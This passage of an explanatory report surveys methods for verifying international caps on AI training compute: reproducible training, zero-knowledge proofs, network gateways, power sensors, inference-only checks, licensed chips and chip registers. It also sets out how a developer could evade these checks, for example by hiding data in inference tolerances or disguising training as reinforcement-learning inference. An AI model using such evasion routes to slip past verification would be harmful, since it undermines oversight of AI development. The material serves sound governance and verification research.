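All of these checks would be simpler if repeating a segment gave exactly the same weights. The Verifier could then compare two hashes instead of choosing a tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain why the weights usually differ. Computers round every result to a limited number of digits, so the sum of several numbers can depend on the order of addition. Different types of GPU divide up the work differently, so they add in different orders. The resulting differences in the weights are tiny at first but grow over many training steps.

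They calculated at a higher precision than the model needs, such as 64 bits for a 32-bit model, and rounded the result after each operation. This usually removes the difference between GPUs. But occasionally two GPUs get results on either side of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other rounds down. The developer therefore records which way it rounded when a result is close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

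With this method, three different Nvidia GPUs produced identical weights for GPT-2 and for ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters. The developer can store the checkpoints' hashes in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare intermediate hashes, halving the search range each time. With 1,000 checkpoints, they find the first disagreement in about ten comparisons. An earlier approach that compared the weights at every step would need more than 140 times as much storage.

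Srivastava and colleagues designed the method for customers who pay someone else to train a model. Their auditor repeats the whole run, which would be far too expensive for routine checks on large developers. The method's high-precision arithmetic is also slow, and the largest runs use 16 bits or fewer to save time. Later work has also sought exact repetition, but by making the developer's own chips always add in the same order.

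### Proving a run without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof could make the trusted cluster unnecessary. The Prover would run the check on its own computers and generate a short proof that the check passed. The Verifier can confirm the proof in milliseconds on a laptop without learning anything about the weights or data. Forging a proof is practically impossible.

Earlier analyses considered this approach promising in principle but impractical for the largest models. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In a June 2026 preprint, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that the earlier systems were impractical because of their design. One of the fastest needed almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed a single input correctly.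 Another took about 250 seconds to prove one step of a limited form of fine-tuning on a model of the same size. A large training run has many thousands of steps, each requiring far more computation than that one.

The earlier systems also proved a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. Proof systems work with exact whole numbers, while GPUs round after each operation, so researchers first had to convert the model into whole-number arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the original computation and describe the rounding itself in whole numbers. Each multiplication and addition then takes about 90 equations, called constraints, to prove. They estimate that proving every operation in one training step of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, which is too many to be practical. Their design therefore proves only a random sample, after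 the Prover has committed to the results.

#### Before and during training

The Prover first publishes a single hash covering the dataset, the initial weights, and a private description of the model and training procedure. The data and weights are in Merkle trees, so the Prover can later show that a particular item was included without revealing the others. The Verifier then picks random examples from the dataset. The Prover carries out one training step on them and proves that the step followed the description, which ties the commitment to a computation actually run on chips.

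During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, that is 756 hashes per step. The Prover links the hashes into a chain in which each entry depends on the one before, so the Prover cannot change an old entry unnoticed.

So far, every record comes from the Prover, which might have invented a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The design therefore needs an independent record, which comes from a device on the cables between the servers. The device hashes the data passing through, and the Prover's records must match these hashes. Ideally, the Verifier would own the device. A programmable network card with signed software would be easier to introduce but would offer less protection against a powerful state. Neither option can capture traffic between chips inside the same server.

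#### Random challenges

Before training starts, the Verifier also commits to a secret random number. It reveals the number only after the Prover has completed its record and the Verifier has signed the record. The number determines which steps, layers and individual results the Prover must prove. The Prover loads the stored weights for a chosen step, repeats the calculation and generates a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

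In a typical matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, the chips calculate about 34 million numbers, and the Verifier would check 4,605 of them. If at least 1% of the numbers were wrong, the chance of missing every wrong one would be at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

Sampling steps gives a much weaker guarantee. If 1% of all steps were false and the Verifier checked 1,000 steps, it would have about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing every false one. With the same number of checks, a single false step in a run of 100,000 would go undetected 99% of the time. Missing one step is acceptable for a compute threshold, because it adds only a hundred-thousandth of the total. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step costs about $14,000, so proving 1,000 would cost $14 million. For a $100 million run, they suggest a budget that includes proofs of only ten full steps, along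 with thousands of cheaper checks on single operations and layers.

### Enforcing a compute cap during the run

Under this design, the Prover can also commit to a maximum amount of computation before it starts. Each proof of a step then includes a running total:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + FLOP in step t

The proof is valid only if the total compute does not exceed the cap. For example, if each step takes 10²⁰ FLOP and the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, the total reaches the cap after 100,000 steps, and the Prover cannot produce a valid proof for the next one. The Verifier learns the cap and the total, but the model's design stays secret.

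The program calculates the FLOP per step from the Prover's own description, so the total is correct only if the description is. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain how the Verifier would notice if the Prover had understated the size of the run:

| What the Prover understated | What would not match |
|---|---|
| Width of the layers | The committed weights would have the wrong shape |
| Number of layers | The chain of layers would end too early, and the network would carry too much data |
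| Amount of data | Some steps would use data outside the committed dataset |
| Number of steps | The network device would count more steps than the Prover declared |

Large understatements of data are easy to detect. If the Prover trained on *a* times as much data as it declared, *Q* random checks would reveal it with probability *1 − a^(−Q)*. For a 99% chance of detection, two checks are enough if the Prover used ten times the declared amount, seven if it used twice the amount, and 49 if it used 10% more. Because these checks are so limited, verifying the compute cap for a $100 million run would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000.

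The total also starts at zero, which is correct only if the initial weights are untrained. The Prover commits to those weights, but the basic design does not prove where they came from, and that proof is left to a later version. A Verifier of non-training would need that addition, or Shavit's rule that initial weights must come from a known program and a short seed. Otherwise the proof would cover only the latest part of a model's training.

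### How firm the estimates are

The table shows the estimated costs for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million.

| Source of the cost | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the calculations exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated |
| Storing weights | Under 0.1% | Estimated |
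| Proving the sampled calculations | About 0.33% | Estimated |
| **Total** | **About 2–10%** | |

This total is far below the earlier figure of 500,000-fold, mostly because of sampling. The earlier figure is for a much more complete proof, while this total covers the slowdown of training and proofs for a small random sample. With 1,000 full-step proofs instead of ten, the total would rise to roughly 16–24%.

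Nobody has measured any of this at frontier scale. The one measured item rose with the amount of text the model processes at a time, from 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens to 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. The test left out tensor parallelism, a common technique in which several chips in a server share each matrix multiplication. With current software, making this technique exactly repeatable cuts communication speed between the chips by 64% to 89%. The authors think this might add 6–10% to the training time, although much of the delay could overlap with other work, and they propose writing special software to avoid the delay.

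The paper assumes that each GPU can prove a million constraints per second, which it says may be optimistic. At that speed, 1,024 GPUs would need about seven hours to prove one full training step.

The 81-terabyte storage figure covers only the latest 100 steps. To answer questions about any step in a run of 100,000, the Prover would have to keep about 81 petabytes or be able to recreate old weights exactly from fewer checkpoints. It could also prove a sample from each short period before deleting the data, but the paper does not establish how strong the guarantee would then be.

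They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until around mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for new chips designed for verification. The shorter estimate depends on researchers in several fields making progress at the same time.

### What is still missing

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The riskiest problem involves backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to adjust each weight. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in the arithmetic GPUs use. The first target is a model of one million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers say they would have to redesign the protocol if this problem has a fundamental obstacle.

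The network witness also needs further development. Its records are useful only if the Verifier can tell which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the training run. Nvidia's standard communication software has no stable format for this, and the layout changes with the software's settings. A device that both sides can inspect would also have to hash more than 400 gigabits per second.

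Hardware errors are another difficulty. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without warning, and the paper predicts hundreds of such errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The Verifier would need a way to tell these errors from deliberate changes, which would require better data on the errors' frequency and patterns.

The design covers only pre-training of dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token. Three extensions are particularly important:

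- In mixture-of-experts models, the model decides during the run which parameters process each token. The Prover would have to commit to these decisions too, and prove that the model made them correctly.
- In reinforcement learning, the Prover could commit to the random seeds instead of the data, and prove that the model produced the data from them. The authors suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks that a program can score automatically.
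- When a run extends over several data centres, different organisations may control different parts of the network. The Verifier would have to combine records from all of them.

The paper describes these as additions rather than a redesign, but its authors haven't built any of them. The gap is serious because the paper counts mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning as increasingly important for the most capable systems. The design would not currently cover DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, for example, because both are mixture-of-experts models.

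### Runs that nobody declared

Even a perfect proof of one run gives the Verifier no information about a run the Prover never declared. Suppose a company with 500,000 H100s proves that it trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days. At Meta's speed, the run used about 6.3 million of the 1.08 billion available chip-hours, or 0.6%. The remaining chip-hours would have been enough for more than 150 times a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

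The proof does not fully account for the 6.3 million hours either, because it establishes how much work the chips did on the declared run but not that they did nothing else. At their theoretical 16-bit peak, the chips could have finished the run in about 2.5 million hours. No developer comes close to that speed, so the time available for other work would be much less than the remaining 3.8 million hours. Still, the Verifier needs separate evidence of when the run started and ended, which chips took part, and whether they had other work.

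Proofs of training support a claim of non-training only when the Prover can match every chip-hour to a proved workload or to proved idle time. These workloads would include thousands of small experiments, fine-tuning jobs and all the computing for the Prover's customers. Existing zero-knowledge systems can prove inference only for models of up to about 13 billion parameters, and they are far too slow for everyday use. For most chip-hours, the Verifier would have to rely on evidence that is easier to produce to show that the work was not a large training run.

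## Evidence from monitoring inside data centres

When proving work cryptographically would take too much computation, a Verifier could instead monitor the cables that carry the chips' data, the electricity the chips draw and the memory they fill. Neither side would then have to trust the chips. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include verification devices outside the chips, and five include tamper-proof cameras.

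### A gateway for all traffic

A network tap copies or hashes the data passing through a cable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Naci Cankaya and colleagues propose placing taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. A Prover that had to account for all the data crossing these cables would find it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building.

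The taps belong to a gateway, which could sit just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption that protects messages on the internet. For each outgoing message, the gateway:

1. overwrites technical fields that the sender could otherwise choose freely, such as port numbers;
2. holds the message briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that its timing carries as little information as possible;
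3. computes a hash of the content, usually for a group of messages at once, and sends only the hash to the Verifier over a separate optical fibre.

The Prover stores the content. The Verifier can later pick any hash and ask for the content behind it. The Prover then loads that content into a secure facility much like Shavit's trusted cluster, where rerunning the declared work must produce the same output. Cankaya and colleagues assume that such a facility exists and leave its design to others.

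The design contains no processor that both parties must trust. The gateway combines a number from each party to produce the random values it writes into the messages. Each party commits to its number before seeing the other's, so neither can use the values to send a signal. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, give each party a copy of what the other's devices transmit. The Prover can therefore confirm that only hashes reach the Verifier, and the Verifier can confirm that the Prover has not altered them.

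The Verifier checks a random sample of the records. If a share *p* of them is false, the chance that *k* checks find at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, the Verifier has a 96% chance of detecting misreporting that affects 0.1% of the records. A very large data centre needs no more checks than a small one, because the required number does not grow with the amount of traffic.

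Proof of non-training is difficult here because a small share of the records can represent a large share of the computing. If 0.1% of the work of 500,000 H100s were falsely reported, it would amount to only 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days at Meta's speed, well below a threshold of 10²⁵. But a training run may send out very little data apart from the finished model. On the paper's worst-case assumptions, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs generates 2,000 tokens per second on each GPU, and each token leaves in about 200 bytes of packaging. That is 80 gigabytes per second, so the weights of Llama 3.1 405B are equivalent to about ten seconds of normal traffic. Random checks work badly when false records are this rare, so the Verifier would also need rules about what kinds of data may leave at all.

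At the same rate, the Prover would have to store about 7 petabytes a day. Cankaya and colleagues still expect storage to be a negligible part of a data centre's costs.

### What the gateway leaves open

The gateway monitors results leaving the building, but not the computation inside. A Prover could carry out a forbidden training run and set off no alarm until it tried to move the model out, by which time it would already have broken an agreement that bans the training. If it used the model on site, it might never set off an alarm. The gateway therefore provides only indirect evidence of compliance. The paper says that a separate check on how much computing took place is necessary, and its authors are working on taps for the cables inside the data centre.

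Some information can also get past the gateway. When the secure facility repeats a piece of inference, it has to tolerate small rounding differences, and a developer could use this tolerance to hide data in a model's answers. The paper estimates that about 0.1 bits could be hidden per token, based on earlier experiments by Rinberg and colleagues with a 30-billion-parameter model. For the 200,000-GPU cluster, that would be 40 megabits per second, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes that the Prover controls every answer and the cluster runs at full capacity. According to the paper, the other routes through the gateway are far smaller.

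The gateway must also be the only way for data to get out. Somebody has to watch the building for hidden cables, radio transmitters and people carrying storage drives, and the paper treats this as a separate problem.

The gateway exists only as a specification and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. According to the paper, existing network equipment does similar processing at full speed. The paper puts the expected cost of a demonstration device at about that of a small team of engineers for a few months, and says that the design still needs empirical testing.

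### Taps closer to the chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a broader system that includes taps inside the data centre. The evidence should identify every forward pass (each time data goes through a model) and record when and on which hardware it ran. The Verifier again receives only hashes and chooses random samples for a secure facility to repeat. If the declared work does not explain the traffic between servers, the chips may have done undeclared work.

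Cankaya doubts that a Verifier needs to know only a model's total training FLOP or how compute is divided between training and inference. He is considering agreements that would also restrict which models a country may use and for what. A compute threshold applies only to the total, so a Verifier of non-training could need less evidence than the full system collects. The Verifier would still need to know what individual jobs were, because the total is only as reliable as the descriptions of the jobs it includes.

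Under the draft's targets, the equipment should fit existing data centres, use existing components and take weeks or months to install. It should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 per chip, 500,000 H100s cost $15 billion, so the equipment to monitor them should cost less than $1.5 billion, and ideally less than $150 million.

Cankaya argues that the system need not be perfect if the Prover wants to avoid getting caught. Cheating is not worthwhile when:

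chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If the penalty for being caught were ten times what a state stood to gain, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it. But this holds only if everyone accepts that the violation was real. A hash can fail to match because of a software fault or a random error in a chip's memory, and a violator could blame either. A Verifier that treated every mismatch as cheating would quickly ruin the agreement. Cankaya therefore proposes testing the system to learn which false alarms are normal, and having the parties agree in advance on how to investigate any other mismatches.

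The taps still require people on site. Guards or cameras would continuously monitor who entered and which devices they touched, and sensors would detect suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would check a random sample of the optical parts and seals.

### Power and other sensors

Chips use electricity and give off heat when they compute, even if their logs omit the work. Baker and colleagues propose sensors as a further layer of verification, separate from the chips' security features and the network taps. The Prover declares which jobs ran on which servers. The Verifier estimates how much activity those jobs should have caused, for instance by running some of them on the same type of hardware, and compares that estimate with the sensor readings. Activity that the declared jobs do not explain may come from undeclared work.

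Comparing power readings with the Prover's declarations could supply evidence that chips were idle when the Prover says they were, which a company's own logs cannot do convincingly. Suppose a Prover declares that 6,000 of its 10,000 chips were busy and the other 4,000 idle. If a busy chip draws 600 watts and an idle one 100 (both assumed figures), the sensors should show 4 megawatts. If all the chips were busy, they would show 6 megawatts, and even a crude sensor could detect the difference.

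Training and inference are harder to tell apart, because both can keep a chip near full power. The pattern of power use over time may help. Chips in a large training run work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, and the Llama team reported swings of tens of megawatts across its data centre. Power use during inference follows customers' requests and is usually less regular. But large swings strain the power grid, which gives operators good reason to smooth them out, so a steady power curve does not rule out training.

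To rule out a 10²⁵ FLOP run over 90 days at a company with 500,000 H100s, the sensors would also have to meet the same 0.64% limit on error as an audit. Electricity meters can be accurate enough, but predictions of how much power an honest job will use probably are not, because that depends on the job's data, the temperature of the room and differences between individual chips. Researchers would have to measure these variations on real clusters, then test whether the method still works when a Prover tries to disguise its work. The sensors also need protection from tampering, since the Prover controls the building. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies in their framework have yet to be built or stress-tested.

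### Showing that the chips trained nothing

All of these methods require the Verifier to distinguish large training runs from smaller, permitted ones. An agreement could remove this requirement by banning all training on the monitored chips for a certain period, while still letting them run finished models for customers. A Prover that shows its chips only ran finished models during that period has also shown that they carried out no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, or above any other threshold. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which declared chips may run existing models but may not do large-scale training.

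The stricter claim that no training took place at all may be easier to verify. Any confirmed training would be a violation, however small, so the parties would not have to decide how to count distillation, merged models or abandoned runs, and a Prover could not appear to stay below the limit by reporting one run as several.

Inference is also simpler to check than training. A training step starts from weights that all the earlier steps produced, so its result makes sense only in the context of those steps. The weights don't change during inference, so the parties can record a hash of each permitted model once, and a Verifier can then check each answer separately using only the model, the question and the settings.

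The disadvantage is that the Prover would have to stop fine-tuning, small experiments and any safety research that involves training, most of which a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would allow. AI Futures Project therefore presents the idea as a temporary step, to be replaced once there are measures that let training resume. It suggests that governments could begin by pausing improvements to frontier models, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to run inference for outside customers, and recommends this first because it is relatively simple.

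### Checking that inference is all there is

#### Recomputing answers

The Verifier would pick random answers and have a trusted facility regenerate them with the permitted model. If the new answers match the originals, that model produced them. The checks are much stronger if the match must be exact, because any tolerance would let data be hidden in the answers.

Exact matches seem achievable. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that inference often gives bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes the outputs of a large mixture-of-experts model repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses the same problem for verification. The Prover would have to log all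 the relevant settings, and the Verifier would need identical hardware or software that imitates it accurately.

The best measured result that the gateway paper cites is less exact. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, checks on the 30-billion-parameter model left less than 0.5% of the theoretical room for hidden data, with one false alarm in 10,000. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a target of 0.01%. If the two percentages measure the same thing, the checks have to become about 50 times tighter to meet that target. A one-terabyte model would then take nearly four months to leave the 200,000-GPU cluster, compared with less than three days at 0.5%.

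#### Filling or wiping memory

Matching answers show what some of the chips did, but they don't rule out other work. The Verifier could therefore try to leave no room for it. One proposal is to fill a server's spare memory with random data and ask for pieces of it at short notice. The server can answer in time only if the data is still in memory.

Filling a server's spare memory might keep it from being used for training, because training needs far more memory than inference. Llama 3.1 405B occupies about 405 gigabytes at 8-bit precision, while training it with common software, at about 16 bytes per parameter, takes roughly 6,500. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves about 235 when it runs the model. The Verifier could not fill all of that without slowing down the service, because the server also needs a changing amount of memory for the conversations it is handling.

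Spare computing time can be filled in a similar way, by giving idle chips calculations that take a known amount of work and have answers the Verifier can check. The drawback is the electricity this uses. If 7% of a company's 500,000 chips would otherwise be idle, and each uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the filler work would need about 49 megawatts.

The essay suggests erasing the chips' memory every few minutes. The server can then reload the permitted model and continue inference, but a training run would lose its latest weights. Assuming an erasure and reload take ten seconds, doing this every five minutes would use about 3% of the chips' time. Cankaya also includes memory wiping among the additional defences in his system, and refers to a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design.

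#### The case for starting here

The essay's author thinks that output recomputation at the target level or frequent memory wipes would each probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. He guesses that developers would need at least a year to invent algorithms that work under these constraints, unless AI greatly accelerates the research. If the measures also take about a year to introduce, governments would have about two years to develop better verification before these simple checks stop working.

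These are one person's estimates, and no government has tried any of this. But inference-only checks could be useful even if they eventually fail, because most of the alternatives, such as zero-knowledge proofs of training and new chips designed for verification, are years away.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Inference-only verification depends on being able to clearly distinguish using a model from training it. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is inference, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes six. If a developer generates eight attempts for every one it learns from, inference accounts for 16 of every 22 operations, or 73%. Its share of chip time is probably higher, since chips generate text less efficiently than they train.

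A Verifier examining these chips would find a permitted model answering questions, and recomputing the answers would confirm this. These answers become part of a training run only when somebody uses them to adjust a model's weights. That step needs fewer chips than the whole run, so an undeclared site doing only this step would need less capacity than the threshold suggests. The same applies to inference that produces synthetic data or text for distillation.

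In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts and the chips that learn from them have to keep exchanging data, and the proposed checks target this exchange. After each round of learning, the updated weights normally go back to the generating chips. A Verifier that recomputes answers with the permitted model would notice that the weights had changed. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, memory wipes would erase new checkpoints before the inference servers had fully received them, and sufficiently exact recomputation would stop the servers from covertly sending attempts out through the network taps. Neither check covers existing methods that learn from attempts by a model that never changes, though these methods generally work less well as the model being trained becomes more different from the one generating the attempts.

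Inference alone could also become enough to cause the harms that a limit on training is meant to prevent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concentrates on training because controls on inference would be more invasive. It warns that innovations making much better use of inference or fine-tuning would be a major risk to the agreement and its verification. If a model already existed that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well.

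*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers such controls, in which classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) would read all prompts, tool use and answers on monitored chips to look for forbidden research. This is far more intrusive than checking that a known model produced an answer. Inference also needs relatively few chips, so the method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all relevant clusters. For these reasons, showing that known chips trained nothing is a reasonable first step for an agreement but a poor basis for a permanent one.

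### Hardware that prevents large training runs

All the checks described so far leave the Prover with chips that can train AI systems. Other proposals would change the chips so that a large training run is impossible or needs permission. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise distinguish checks on chip activity, which catch prohibited work as it runs, from hardware controls, which limit what a chip can do.

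#### Flexible guarantees

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, an idea Petrie and Aarne developed in a three-part series in 2025. A second processor checks the AI chip's work against agreed rules, which could include a maximum size for training runs. An enclosure protects both devices from tampering, and the hardware would have to withstand even attempts by states. The designs would be open source so that every party could examine them.

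"Flexible" means that the parties could change the rules without replacing the chips. An update would require a cryptographic procedure that the parties control together. If the threshold has to fall as training methods become more efficient, the chips could receive the new limit on an agreed date. The report describes a goal, and hardware that reliably withstands a determined state does not yet exist.

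#### Chips that need a licence

Petrie has also designed a simpler control, in which small security circuits all over the chip switch off essential functions unless they regularly receive a new licence. Each circuit generates a random number, the chip's owner sends it to the authority, and the authority returns a signed licence valid only for that number. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, one circuit takes about 40,000 transistors. A chip with 5,000 circuits would need only 200 million transistors for them, or 0.25% of the 80 billion in an H100.

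Such a licence can limit how long a chip runs, but it applies equally to training and inference, so the authority would still need other evidence of what the chip was doing before renewing the licence. The main advantage of licensing is that a missing chip would stop working when its last licence expired. Under other designs, a large training run could start only after all the parties had signed it.

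#### Restricting operations or connections

Blocking training by type of calculation is difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of software that prohibits backpropagation as low, estimates that it would take 2 to 15 years to develop, and notes that it may be impossible. Backpropagation is mathematically similar to other operations, so developers would probably have to use approved libraries instead of writing their own low-level code.

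Limiting connections looks more practical. Manufacturers could give each chip fast links to only a small fixed group, such as 128 chips. The same source rates this as medium feasibility and estimates it would take three to five years. A group of 128 H100s would take about six years to do 10²⁵ FLOP at Meta's speed, or two and a half years at their 16-bit peak. The limit is much weaker for low thresholds, since the group could do 10²⁴ FLOP in seven and a half months at Meta's speed. It also weakens as chips get faster and as researchers learn to train models over slow connections between groups.

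### Inference-only chips and the "hardwired pause"

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper that proposes a "hardwired pause" of about ten years on training frontier models. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train such models and would make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict certain operations needed for training and specialise in those needed for inference. The chips could also block any model that had not passed agreed safety tests.

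The most restrictive version builds one model's weights permanently into the chip, so the chip cannot train that model. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen write in Mint that model-specific chips already exist. The company Taalas, for instance, has put Llama 3.1 8B into a chip called HC1 and claims a speed of about 17,000 tokens per second per user.

Doing the same for a much larger model is expensive. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) calculates that a straightforward version for gpt-oss 120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, would need more than $6 billion of photomasks, the templates for printing circuits. It proposes a cheaper method, so far only a design study, that stores the weights in the chip's metal wiring. Buyers also have little reason to invest in a chip for one model when a better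 model may appear within months. The three authors point out that a pause would remove much of this problem.

If someone discovered a dangerous flaw in a fixed model after manufacture, its owner could add filters around the chip but could not retrain the model. This disadvantage is easy to overlook because current models are soon replaced. Less specialised inference-only chips avoid the problem because they can load any approved model, but they need a secure way to recognise approved weights.

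#### The chips that already exist

Companies and governments already own millions of chips that can be used to train AI systems, so new chips do not solve the immediate problem. The plan would phase out the existing chips once production of the new ones had increased. Until then, verifiers would have to find and register the vast majority of existing chips and check, with the methods described above, that they were not being used for training. Fithian acknowledges that the verification tools are still under development.

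He is optimistic because a violator would have to disguise work on a scale similar to the training of GPT-6 Astra, for which he estimates OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. This argument is good for a rule against exceeding today's frontier, but much weaker for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which a few thousand H100s could reach.

Better training methods could also make the remaining chips far more useful over ten years. If efficiency improved threefold every year, a run that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take only 1.7 × 10²² FLOP after ten years, which six H100s could do in 90 days. A ban on large runs might slow the gains, but even a twentyfold gain over the same period would cut the compute needed to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The authors accept that how long the pause can last depends on the pace of these gains.

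They would also allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. A Verifier would have to watch these sites as closely as any data centre under a compute threshold, but there would be far fewer of them.

### Prevention compared with detection

Prevention can stop a developer from creating a forbidden model, whereas detection may come only after the training run has ended. Prevention could also reveal less to the Verifier. If a chip cannot train, nobody needs to examine the data and conversations it processes, although somebody must still confirm that the chip is what its manufacturer claims.

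Detection can start earlier and adapt more easily than restrictions built into chips. Engineers can add taps and sensors to chips already in use, and change what they look for when training methods change. A built-in restriction can't be changed after the chip is made unless its designers included a secure way to update it. A false alarm from a tap leads to an investigation, while a faulty licence or an overly broad restriction could shut down a hospital's AI service.

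If a Prover secretly removed a restriction from its chips, the chips could be used for training as normal and the restriction would raise no alarm, but monitoring of the data centre could still reveal the training run. Verifiers would need monitoring anyway during the long transition to new hardware, and afterwards they could use it to check whether the restrictions still worked.

A ban on making training-capable chips would also change what the Verifier has to search for, because the existing stock could no longer grow legally and its chips would gradually fail or become obsolete. Each chip missing from the register would matter more as training became more efficient. Neither a tap on a declared data centre nor a restriction built into a new chip can locate the missing chips.

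## Evidence that no chips are hidden

A Verifier can examine the chips it knows about, but to conclude that no others are hidden, it has to search and find none, so the reliability of that conclusion depends on how thorough the search is. A prohibited run could also use a very small share of the world's chips. At the speed Meta reached, a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,200 H100s, and the world has the equivalent of at least 20 million. To rule out the run by counting alone, a Verifier would have to account for more than 99.98% of that total.

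Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search gets easier if no new chip can leave the factory unrecorded. The Verifier then has to look for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, because the hidden stock cannot grow afterwards.

### Following new chips from the factory

Very few companies can make the parts of an AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could monitor production at these sites and, in the worst case, stop it.

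Governments in the agreement would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored facility. They would normally refuse transfers of chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the agreement, and a factory whose output nobody could track would have to stop production.

A register of this kind would need an entry for each chip, which every company that handled the chip would update. The totals would then have to balance:

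chips made = chips installed + chips in stock or transit + chips retired + chips missing

The Verifier could compare the number of accelerators a chip designer reports with other companies' records. If the designer reported 100,000 accelerators but had bought enough memory for 110,000, it would have to explain the difference.

Many chips would be in stock or in transit. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip ownership, Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales. At $30,000 each, 3,200 H100s cost $96 million, less than 0.5% of the value of that inventory. Chips can also take weeks or months to go from a server assembler to a working data centre. The register would also need evidence that retired chips had been destroyed.

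After installation, an entry shows only where a chip was when somebody last confirmed it. Inspectors could visit a random sample, or the chips could report their own location. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, would require location verification within 180 days and oblige exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. An amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to issue a final rule. The bill is meant to catch smuggling. The responsible US agency has struggled to do this with resources that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes as extremely constrained.

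The supply chain will probably become less concentrated. China's Huawei designs its own AI chips, and Chinese companies are producing more high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. A register covering only TSMC and the three large memory makers would then miss a growing number of chips, and China would have to open its factories to monitoring.

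Secret factories are a more distant concern. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that factories for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret today. If the threshold fell far enough, simpler factories might suffice, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres the Verifier would be looking for by then.

The initial search will be much harder if governments delay starting a chip register. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the total computing power of unregistered chips will also grow about 2.5-fold for each year that governments wait.

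### Counting the chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses, so one newer chip can count as two or more.

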